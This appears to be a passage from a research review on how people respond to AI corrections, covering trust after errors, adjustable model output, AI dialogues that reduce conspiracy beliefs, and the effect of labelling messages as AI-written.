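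Some of the review's broader claims look weaker in the detailed output. Valenzuela says in Esade's article, also titled *Not all AI is created equal*, that responses are most negative in high-stakes domains. But the direct comparison gave −0.28 for high-stakes tasks and −0.17 for low-stakes tasks, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.11), and the transport average is based on seven results. According to the abstract, effects shrink in more realistic research, but field settings, real incentives and measures of actual behavior each made no significant difference when tested separately.

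The two reviews differ on robots. Qin and colleagues found appreciation more pronounced for robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found robots the least popular form of AI, though from only 13 results. Both reviews found that people favour AI less when the same participants judge both the AI and the human, perhaps because the comparison reminds them of what a human offers. However, in Logg and colleagues' experiments, 75% of people who chose between an algorithm's advice and another participant's picked the algorithm.

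For understanding corrections, the largest gap in the reviews is the lack of evidence on AI that gives reasons. The AI gave no explanation in 427 of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues collected, and only 67 results recorded what people did rather than what they thought or intended. A preference for AI also doesn't show whether people can tell its right advice from its wrong advice. The reviews can mainly help a designer predict how people will first react to an unexplained verdict.

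### Caution that acceptance rates miss

People can accept AI and human advice equally often and still handle the two differently. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 online participants X-rays of limbs. A label above each image said whether the bone was fractured and whether that verdict came from an AI or from other participants. Participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 65% of the time.

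Participants agreed with the two sources equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice. To interpret the delay, the researchers used a model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately, and the first to reach its threshold decides the answer. Roughly,

$$\text{response time} = \frac{\text{distance to the threshold}}{\text{rate at which evidence builds up}} + \text{time to see the image and press a key}$$

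When people agreed with correct advice, evidence built up at an estimated 4.01 units per second, whether the advice came from a human or an AI. It had to build up by 3.51 units to reach the threshold for human advice and 3.90 units for AI advice. The extra 0.39 units would take about 97 milliseconds, close to the delay the researchers observed.

This points to general caution. Participants appeared to need more evidence before giving either answer, whereas simple distrust of the AI might have started them out closer to disagreeing with it. The caution had no visible benefit, since they caught no more of the AI's errors than of the human ones.

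In a second experiment, another 46 people read that the human advice came from trained radiologists. The delay shrank to 47 milliseconds, and the difference in thresholds was less consistent. This time acceptance also differed slightly. When the advice correctly said that a bone was not broken, participants agreed with 92% of the radiologists' verdicts and 88% of the AI's. Van Maanen and colleagues describe this effect as small. The participants' readiness to agree with advice from any source was 5 to 30 times as large.

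### What one mistake should do to trust

The more a person already knows about an AI's record, the less confidence they should lose after one mistake. If someone has seen an AI get 9 out of 10 answers right, one more error lowers its record from 90% to 82% (9 out of 11). Someone who has seen it get 90 out of 100 right should lower their estimate only to 89%.

In the first section's example, a denial from an AI thought to be right 90% of the time lowered confidence in a claim from 80% to 31%. After that one extra error, the same denial should lower confidence only to 47% for the person who has seen the short record, and to 33% for the person who has seen the long one. Even a perfectly rational user should therefore lose more trust in an AI after an early mistake than after a late one.

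This suggests publishing the AI's record before it makes a visible mistake, but disclosing its errors may make people less willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told participants in advance how far off a model was on average. On the airline task, 47% chose the model over their own forecasts when they could not change its output. In Logg and colleagues' version of the task, which did not tell participants the average error, 66% chose the model. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including pay and the number of forecasts, so the size of the gap is only suggestive.

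### Letting people adjust the output

The same paper tested letting people adjust a model's forecasts as a remedy. In its first study, 288 people forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and were offered a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when people could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

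A very small amount of control was enough. Another study offered 816 people different limits on how far they could change each forecast:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People made these choices before seeing any results, so the figures do not show whether control protects trust after an error. A further study with 818 people tested this. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students, and the others could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only those who had been unable to adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, though their forecasts had been slightly better. In the next round,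 12% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it.

Limiting how much people could adjust the model's estimates kept them from making those estimates much less accurate. In the second round, people who chose to adjust within 10 percentiles missed by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so some of these differences may reflect who chose each one.

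A limit can also stop people from fixing a serious error. Suppose the model puts a student at the 40th percentile because someone mistyped a grade, and a teacher spots the mistake and knows the right figure is nearer 80. If the teacher can move the forecast by only 10 percentile points, it will still be about 30 points too low. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply chains in which experts' large adjustments improved forecasts while their small ones did not. Tight limits suit tasks in which the user has no relevant information beyond what the model already uses.

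The nearest equivalent for a written correction is letting people accept part of it or edit the suggested change. Nobody in these experiments edited a chatbot's text, so this is an extrapolation. Zehnle and colleagues provide some support for it. They found an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy.

### Explaining, apologising and learning

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) followed 294 people through three rounds of financial advice. One piece of wrong advice reduced trust substantially, accounting for about 14% of the variation in trust. An explanation after the error restored trust, and there was some evidence that trust rose above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

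Higher trust after a mistake needs a justification, even if it might please a company, because the mistake is evidence that the AI is less reliable than people thought. An explanation could outweigh that evidence if it helped people predict the next error. If it only made the AI sound competent, they would be more likely to accept its next wrong correction. Han and Ko set out to measure trust, satisfaction and intention to rely on the adviser, but none of these measures can distinguish between the two cases.

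An apology is harder to justify on these grounds. Han and Ko draw on research on trust between people, which distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity and finds that explaining the cause helps with failures of competence. "Sorry about that" doesn't explain the cause. Unless AI systems that apologise are more often right afterwards, an apology shouldn't change a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy. Han and Ko's experiment tested explanations, so it can't show what an apology does by itself.

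Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rated themselves and other participants as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Average scores ran from 3.67 to 3.91 on a scale where 3 meant equally good and 5 meant that the human was much better. The researchers suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion to them, but did not test this. With a language model, a demonstration of learning could easily mislead people. A chatbot can take a user's correction into account for the rest of the conversation, but it may repeat the error with the next user unless the developer changes something.

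Companies may also need to reduce people's reliance on language models. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people often kept following an assistant that they rated as unreliable. The assistant discussed the questions with them, which the statistical models in the older studies could not do. A company that works only on restoring trust in its chatbot may therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

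### Choosing the tasks and planning for the first mistake

A task on which people welcome AI is not always a good one to give it. What matters is how many answers the AI turns from wrong to right, minus how many it turns from right to wrong. In the notation of the previous section, where *q* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right,

$$\text{net gain per disagreement} = qT - (1-q)(1-R)$$

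Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is considering two tools. People like the sales forecaster and accept 80% of its right corrections and 70% of its wrong ones, but it is right in only 35% of disagreements. In 100 disagreements, it would fix 28 answers and spoil about 45. People are wary of the skin-lesion checker and accept 35% of its right corrections and 15% of its wrong ones. If it is right in 75% of disagreements, it would fix about 26 answers and spoil about 4. A designer should therefore estimate *q*, the share of disagreements in which the tool is right, before asking what people prefer. The sales forecaster needs to become more accurate before anyone makes it more persuasive. It is worth trying to get people to accept more of the lesion checker's corrections, perhaps by letting them reject part of its advice.

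After the first visible mistake, the most useful thing to tell people is where else the same fault could occur. Suppose an AI critic has made 200 comments on a team's code, 180 of them right, when a programmer notices that one about a date is a false alarm. The developers check and find that 30 of the comments were about dates, and only 15 of those were right. On everything else, the critic was right 165 times out of 170, or 97%. Programmers who know only the overall figure of 90% will trust the critic too much on dates and too little elsewhere.

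The developers can publish both figures, fix the handling of dates, and hold back comments on dates until new tests show that the fix has worked. If they can't find a pattern in the errors, they should publish the overall record and not try to raise people's lowered trust. In either case, they should measure the share of right comments and the share of wrong comments that programmers accept, both before and after the announcement. If both shares go up, the announcement has made programmers more compliant without making them better at spotting false alarms.

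## Choosing what the correction says

After choosing the task, a designer has to decide whether the AI should rely on evidence, sympathy, stories or sheer volume. In the most informative experiments on that choice, researchers ran the same conversation with thousands of people who believed conspiracy theories, then changed one feature of it at a time.

### A debunking dialogue from the participant's side

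In a debunking dialogue, a language model argues against a false belief that the participant has described. Later studies have largely kept the procedure that Costello, Pennycook and Rand developed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

The participant joins a paid online survey. It starts with a short writing task that screens out automated answers and people who won't write. The participant then answers questions about their background and views on AI. Next, the survey explains that some people attribute major events to secret plans, and asks whether the participant finds any such theory convincing. The following page quotes their answer and asks what led them to it, such as evidence, events or personal experience. A language model condenses both answers into one sentence, for example that the US faked the Moon landing to assert technological superiority.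 The participant then rates how sure they are that the sentence is true.

The participant now reads that they will have a conversation with an advanced AI. The model receives the sentence, the rating and the participant's reasons as though they were an opening message. It has instructions to persuade the participant, in simple language, to stop believing the theory, and it can't search the web. The participant waits on a loading screen until the whole reply appears at once. Replies are often several hundred words long, with headings and lists. The participant answers, and the conversation continues until the AI has replied three times, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The participant then sees the original sentence again and gives it a new rating.

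The participant therefore first reads an answer to their own reasons, such as a response about the flag if they mentioned it. Pennycook says in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) that evidence matters more than the researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs."

### The 2024 results and their correction

The original paper reported two experiments with 2,190 American believers. Those who discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, became about 20% less confident in it. In the first experiment, their confidence fell 16.8 points more than that of a control group, who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, and 27.4% of them finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second, the gap was 12.3 points.

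Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment to rate their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. About a third didn't respond at two months. Even if all of those people had returned to their old belief, the average effect would still have been around 11 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the AI had not discussed, also fell, by about 3 points.

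Since the model couldn't look anything up, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in a sample of conversations covering 11 common kinds of theory. The checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false. In a later experiment the AI made about 26 claims per conversation, so even at this low error rate, roughly one conversation in five would include something misleading. The sample was small enough that the true rate of misleading claims could be several times higher.

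The same model did much worse at writing petitions. The researchers told it to write one against each participant's theory, for the participant to sign. But when crowd workers read 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters judged only 199 to oppose the theory at all. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition calling for more government openness about aliens.

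In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the journal looks into them. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had told the journal that their analysis didn't apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments.

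*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the public archive, has included corrected files since September 29, 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The revised abstract still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that remained after two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly, but the main result still holds, and the same researchers have since replicated it in new samples.

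### Taking away one feature at a time

The 2024 conversation combined evidence with a courteous tone, long replies, an apparently neutral speaker and three rounds of discussion, any of which might have done the work. For *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues ran the conversation again with 2,193 believers in two experiments. The first had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Some participants had the ordinary conversation, and each of the other groups had a version with one change:

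| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Replies about half as long | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Survey presents the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Survey says the AI will try to persuade | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
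| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Belief rated before the person explains their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the no-facts version did clearly worse. In that version, the AI had to make clear that it thought the theory was false without using evidence, counterarguments, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. Among people who began above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the ordinary conversation.

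Some of the 3.8-point drop in the no-facts version would probably have happened anyway. The first experiment had no control group, but people in the second experiment who talked about something else dropped 1.4 points. Subtracting that from the drop in each version leaves about 2.4 points for the no-facts version and 9.5 for the ordinary one, so the no-facts version had roughly a quarter of the ordinary one's effect.

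That result is evidence against the idea that people mainly defer to the AI. Participants in both versions talked to the same model, described to them in the same way, and it told all of them they were wrong. If its opinion alone were very persuasive, the version without facts should have worked well. These participants gave the AI's unsupported opinion far less weight than the person in the earlier Bayesian example did, whose confidence should fall from 80% to 31%.

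The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the effect depends on a conversation. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. After adjusting for starting beliefs and the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it. A single message also takes the reader less time.

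### What these comparisons could have missed

The first experiment could reliably detect only changes that weakened the effect by at least 6 or 7 points, or 53 to 63% of the ordinary conversation's effect. If the AI's apparent neutrality accounted for a third of the effect, or 3.6 points, the experiment would have had only a 30 to 40% chance of detecting the drop when that neutrality was removed. There is stronger evidence that much of the effect survived the changes. For every version except no-facts, Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half the effect remained.

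Removing one feature at a time can also hide the effects of features that substitute for each other. For example, people might give way because a long reply leaves them with nothing to say, or because a patient one makes it easy to concede. If either is enough, removing only the length or only the patience would change little. The researchers didn't remove features in combination.

Every version was tailored to the participant. Even the single message answered the reasons the participant had given. The researchers argue that tailoring is why the AI succeeds where leaflets have failed. This explanation is reasonable, but these experiments can't show how much worse a good general article on the Moon landings would have done.

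The no-facts instructions removed several things together, including specific facts, sources, logic and questions that encourage critical thinking, so we can infer little from them about a chatbot that offers no evidence but asks people to examine their own. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes such a chatbot, which prompts people to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy beliefs. Believers who talked to it held those beliefs less firmly afterward. Counterevidence is one way to lower belief, and getting people to look harder at their own reasons may be another.

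### One answer with evidence and one without

In transcripts of the conversations that allowed evidence, participants who believed the Moon landing was faked read that the flag "had a horizontal rod along the top edge to hold it out." In the no-facts version, a participant who was 83% sure of the hoax read that the theory was "like a thrilling book or movie that draws you in." The message then praised the dreams and determination that had taken people to the Moon.

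Someone who accepts the sentence about the rod can no longer use the flag as evidence for the hoax, and can check the sentence against a photograph. The other message assumes the landings happened and doesn't explain the flag.

Yet the belief of the person who read the second message fell from 83 to 39, much further than the average in any version. A designer who judged by that transcript would choose the weaker approach. Other people in the no-facts group didn't change their beliefs at all. One person, who was 60% sure that the US government had orchestrated the 9/11 attacks, stayed at 60% after reading a request to "imagine the immense heartache and loss that day brought to so many families." The message also suggested that dropping unsupported claims would honor the dead, which comes close to accusing the believer of disrespect.

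Some no-facts messages contained an argument despite the instructions. One used the same reasoning as the argument about keeping a Moon hoax secret. It asked a believer in an ancient secret society to consider how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a worldwide group keeping one for centuries. The participant's belief fell from 75 to 50. The average of 3.8 points may therefore slightly overstate the effect of messages without reasons.

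### Facts, warmth and stories in the AI's messages

To compare the messages, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, then combined the strategies into five groups. The "facts and evidence" group was mostly rebuttal, covering contrary evidence, other explanations for the same events, and flaws in the person's reasoning. The other four groups were sources and experts; rapport; stories and metaphors; and appeals to empathy together with warnings about the harm conspiracy beliefs do.

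Telling the AI to avoid facts lowered its score for facts and evidence by 1.9 standard deviations and raised its score for stories by 1.8. Its rapport score hardly changed, yet its effect on belief collapsed. The inform-only and half-length versions kept nearly all the evidence but scored 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations lower on rapport, and they reduced belief at least as much as the ordinary AI did. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

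Differences between individual messages pointed the same way. Belief fell 4.9 points more when a message scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence, and 3.2 points more when it scored one standard deviation higher on sources and experts. Estimates for the other three groups were between 0 and −1.1, and none was distinguishable from zero. These figures need more caution, because a language model has better evidence to offer against some beliefs than others. For example, it can provide many facts about the Apollo flag but very few about a vague suspicion that powerful people are up to something. If the first sort of belief is also easier to give up, facts will look more persuasive than they are.

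"Facts" is also an imprecise word for what helped. The researchers extracted about 58,000 claims from the two experiments and sorted them by type. Belief didn't fall reliably further in conversations with a larger share of specific factual claims, such as the one about the rod. It did fall further in conversations with a larger share of logical claims, such as the one about keeping the secret, by about 1.5 points for each extra 10 percentage points. It fell about 2 points less for each extra 10 percentage points of moral and political claims. A list of true statements may do little unless the AI explains what they imply for the belief.

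Participants' own explanations fit this reasonably well. In the versions that allowed evidence, participants credited the AI's facts, logic or answers to their doubts in 34.5% of explanations, compared with 5.2% in the no-facts version. In 24.1% of explanations from the no-facts version, they complained that the AI had strayed from the subject or treated it superficially. One person who wasn't persuaded by an AI wrote, "I wanted their sources." People aren't always good judges of what changed their minds, but the complaints show that participants noticed what was missing.

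### Who changed their minds

Trust in AI made some difference. Costello and colleagues combined data from 2,594 people in their second experiment and the two from 2024, and found that each additional point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change. People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved 10.7 points more than the control group. Evidence reduces the need to trust the AI but doesn't remove it, particularly when the AI only describes the evidence and participants would have to find it themselves.

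The researchers also asked whether people close to the participant shared the belief, on a scale from 0 (none of them) to 100 (all of them). They found no reliable link between the answers and the size of the effect, but the conversation may still work less well on beliefs held by a whole family or community. The estimate implies that it would have about 6.5 points less effect on someone whose friends and family all shared the belief than on someone whose friends and family did not, with a plausible range from 19 points less to 6 points more. People who answered 80 or above moved 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with an average of about 13, so the conversation still worked on them, though perhaps only half as well.

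In the first 2024 experiment, scoring one standard deviation higher on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to revise beliefs when the evidence changes, was associated with an effect 3.7 points larger. People one standard deviation below average still moved about 12 points. The evidence for a link was very weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.09. Participants also answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have called themselves open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

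Having heard many counterarguments before made no detectable difference to how much people changed their views. People who remembered those arguments as weaker changed their views less, by 3.5 points for each standard deviation. They may have already heard the AI's best points, or they may find any counterargument weak.

### Beliefs that were partly true

A conspiracy theory can be true, but the AI was instructed to argue against whichever one a person described. Costello and colleagues had a web-searching model judge each belief. In the first experiment, the model labeled 70% of the beliefs false or mostly false, 19% mixed and 7.5% plausible or mostly true. The rest were too vague to check.

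The ordinary conversation lowered belief by 13.4 points when the theory was false or mostly false, compared with 11.0 overall. If such theories were equally common in every version, belief in the others fell by only about 5 points. Participants, or the AI, seem to have distinguished somewhat between weak theories and better ones. In 2024, belief did not fall significantly among people who named a plainly true theory, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, but there were so few of them that the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

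These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how well people reject wrong corrections. A model trained on mostly accurate text may argue poorly against the truth, even when told to argue against it. An AI given convincing false evidence would be a harder test.

### How many facts to give

Political arguments have generally been more persuasive when they made more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), ran large experiments in which language models argued about British political issues under different instructions. The most effective instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence. For each set of instructions, the researchers calculated the average number of claims the model made, which they call information density, and participants' average attitude afterward.

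The researchers had good reason to compare instructions instead of individual conversations. A curious person may ask more questions, hear more claims, and be readier to change their mind regardless. In a comparison of conversations, the effect of that curiosity would look like an effect of the claims. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so each set reached a similar mix of people. But random assignment doesn't isolate the number of claims, because an instruction to use many facts may also make replies longer or more confident. And because the researchers measured attitudes, a larger shift doesn't mean that people ended up better informed.

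The half-length version of the debunking dialogue appears to contradict this. It contained 52% fewer words and 32% fewer claims than the ordinary version, but it lowered belief by 13.8 points instead of 10.9. The two findings are compatible if extra claims bring diminishing returns, for example if each halving of the number of specific factual claims weakens the effect by the same amount. The ordinary conversation contained about 13 such claims, the half-length version about 8 and the no-facts version 0.7. Going from 13 to 0.7 takes 4.2 halvings and reduced the effect by about 7.2 points, or 1.7 points per halving. Going from 13 to 8 is only 0.7 of a halving, so the shorter replies should have reduced the effect by about 1.2 points.

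The experiment couldn't have detected such a small loss. The plausible range for the half-length version, relative to the ordinary one, ran from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. (The calculation is only a check on whether the findings can both be true, since the no-facts version lacked reasoning as well as facts.)

The two kinds of belief may also differ in what supports them. Someone's view on a tax can rest on dozens of loose considerations, so each new consideration may shift it slightly. A belief that the Moon landings were faked often rests on a few particular observations, and once the AI has dealt with those, another ten facts about the Apollo program have less effect. Neither set of experiments tested this, but it would explain why the number of specific factual claims in a debunking conversation, by itself, had no visible relationship with how far belief fell.

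### Could a person with the same evidence do as well?

If a correction works mainly because of its evidence, it shouldn't need to come from a machine. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The best comparison with human persuaders is Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which the AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

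The researchers then limited how much the AI could write, and its persuasiveness dropped to human levels. They also estimated a model of roughly this form:

$$\text{attitude afterward} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{claims}) + \beta_2\,\text{AI} + \text{other factors}$$

Here, *claims* is the number of checkable factual claims in the conversation, and *AI* is 1 if the persuader was an AI and 0 if it was a person. The logarithm means going from 5 claims to 10 has the same effect as going from 10 to 20. If the number of claims explained the AI's whole advantage, $\beta_2$ would be zero, because a person and an AI who made the same number of claims would be equally persuasive. The researchers concluded that the number of claims explained much of the advantage. It also helped explain why some people were more persuasive than others.

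This supports the suggestion but doesn't prove it. Limiting the AI's output reduces everything it writes, including examples, courtesies and answers to objections. Human persuaders who make more claims may also make better ones because they are better prepared.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the debunking dialogue worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A language model still wrote the replies, so the experiment shows that labeling them as human does no harm, but not that a human could have come up with the same replies.

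Finding the right facts is the hard part because people believe such different theories. When Costello and colleagues grouped their participants' theories by subject, they got 18 topics, and about 41% of the theories didn't fit any of them. The most common topic, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, accounted for only 13%, so a volunteer who had mastered the Kennedy evidence would be unprepared for seven people out of eight. A volunteer would also be slowed by typing, since the AI wrote about 1,200 words in the ordinary dialogue, which would take a person half an hour at 40 words a minute.

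None of these experiments directly tested how well people do when they have the AI's evidence and time to use it. Based on these results, a person typing from memory would probably do worse than the AI. A well-briefed doctor, teacher or relative might come close, and could do better than the AI with someone who distrusts it. The briefing could be short enough to read aloud, since a single written message kept most of the dialogue's effect.

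### Drafting the message

The half-length version is the best starting point for a designer. Its replies averaged about 200 words and six claims, and there was no sign that they worked less well than replies twice as long. They also give people less to check.

The system has to ask for the person's reasons first, because it can't address reasons the person hasn't mentioned. For the Moon sceptic, it would begin with the rod that held out the flag, link to a photograph that shows it, and explain that the flag would look the same without wind, so it can't be evidence of a film set. It could then add one broader argument, such as how hard the secret would be to keep.

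Developers can drop instructions to build rapport or tell stories unless a trial on the actual users shows that they help. Their main drawback is that they leave less room for the flag, since a 200-word reply with 80 words of sympathy and metaphor has only 120 left. The debunking experiments don't support making the AI rude, however, because even the versions that scored low on rapport came from a model that was civil by default.

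## Deciding whether to name the speaker as an AI

After drafting the message about the flag, a designer has to decide what to tell readers about who wrote it. Researchers can easily test such a source label by showing all participants AI-written text and telling some of them that a person wrote it. In the European Union, the law now settles most of this question for chatbots that the public can use, so for many designers the experiments mainly show the drawbacks of an honest label.

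### Why an AI label could help or hurt

Boissin and colleagues suggest that people might listen more readily to an AI because it is neither a Democrat nor a Republican, which gives partisans less reason to suspect an agenda, and because people can admit doubts to it in private without embarrassment. Ballot and colleagues similarly expected an AI label to help because people would feel less pushed by a machine, worry less about being judged and assume it was neutral.

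There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* that a health authority, unlike a chatbot, has a professional mandate and answers to the public. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes earlier research on messages promoting vaccination. People who didn't know the sources rated AI-written messages above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but people who knew the sources preferred the agency's.

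In the first section's formula, labeling the speaker as an AI can change *r* (how often the person thinks the speaker is right) or *m* (the chance that the speaker would deny the claim regardless). Neither matters much once the person has checked the evidence, so a label should matter most for corrections that people can't or don't check.

### "AI" against "expert"

Boissin and colleagues recruited 955 people, of whom 506 believed a conspiracy theory and 449 held some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o argued against the belief in two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and the rest that they were talking to an expert, and also varied whether the replies sounded human. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither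 the label nor the tone made a detectable difference.

The Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect compares a model containing six extra terms (the label, the tone, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief) with a model containing none of them, so it doesn't measure the evidence about the label alone. If the six terms contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 9 (9⁶ ≈ 530,000). On that rough estimate, someone who began with even odds should be about 90% sure that the label made no difference.

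When asked about the conversation afterward, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who had detected the AI did not change the result. More people dropped out under the "expert" label (47.5%) than under the AI label (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded.

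*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) used more explicit labels. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. The message was credited to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Those credited to AI moved it 1.0 point less than those credited to a human, with a plausible range from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Few people had firm views on these little-discussed policies, so the experiment tested persuasion more than correction.

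An AI label can also have no effect because people already know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that such a label did not affect persuasion, but 98% of the people who saw no label had recognised that they were talking to a chatbot.

### COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs

Ballot and colleagues found a clear difference in a study of 554 people from the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. One group talked to an AI, a control group discussed the fire service with an AI, and a third group believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Claude Sonnet 4 actually wrote all the replies, and a second copy of the model rewrote those about the conspiracy theories to sound human, whichever label the participant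 had seen.

To make the human label believable, the researchers ran the study only during office hours, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and invented reasons for the conversation, such as training journalists to discuss complicated topics.

Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human label, while it rose by 0.8 in the control group. The gap between the labels was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). The results did not depend on which of the three people participants thought they were talking to. After the conversation, 18% of the human-label group and 12% of the AI-label group had fallen below the midpoint, a difference that could be due to chance.

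Contrary to predictions, participants found the AI less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom and self-image. The human scored 0.68 points higher for neutrality on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality was associated with a 5.65-point larger fall in belief. Multiplying the two gives just under 4 points, roughly two thirds of the difference in belief change between the two labels.

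Perceived neutrality is therefore the most likely explanation for how the label affects belief, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led them to see the speaker as more neutral. The cover story could also have made the human seem neutral. It presented the human as a trainee practising difficult conversations, which is an innocent reason to disagree with a stranger, while the AI was given no such reason.

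### The 87 people who saw through the label

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human. This removed nearly a third of the human-label group, leaving about 182 people. Nobody in the AI-label group could be excluded for this reason, so any unusually suspicious people in that group stayed in the study.

The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. They differed in gender, but adjusting for that did not remove the effect. The researchers acknowledge that these checks can't rule out the main worry, that people who accept a false story about the speaker are easier to persuade in general.

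As a rough calculation, suppose that no label would have persuaded the doubters, and that people like them made up the same share of the AI-label group. If those people's belief didn't move at all, belief in the rest of that group must have fallen by about 10.4 points to give the average of 7.1. The fair comparison would then be 13 against 10.4, which shrinks the label's effect from 5.9 points to about 2.5. For selection to explain the whole gap, the suspicious people in the AI-label group would have had to become about 5 points more confident in their theories. That seems unlikely, so the human label probably did help, though perhaps by much less than 5.9 points.

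Boissin and colleagues faced the opposite problem, because their main analysis kept people who had seen through the "expert" label. If a 5.9-point advantage applied only to the 45% who clearly thought the speaker was human, the average gap would be 2.6 points. Based on the precision of its other comparisons, the study would have missed a gap that small about four times in ten.

### Being human and being an expert

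Calling a speaker an "expert" implies that they are human and that they have special knowledge, and either might affect whether people accept a correction. In *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues separated the two by presenting the speaker to some participants as a human with no special knowledge. They recruited 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief and had them talk to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey taker who disagreed with them.

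Participants became less certain of their inaccurate beliefs whether the speaker was labeled as ChatGPT, an expert, or an ordinary survey taker, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. The expert label worked better than the survey-taker label, but the ChatGPT label did not. This doesn't show that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label. Seeing AI as objective and knowledgeable made no detectable difference to how well the ChatGPT label worked. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) also reports that the conversations did not reduce certainty in two beliefs associated with Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

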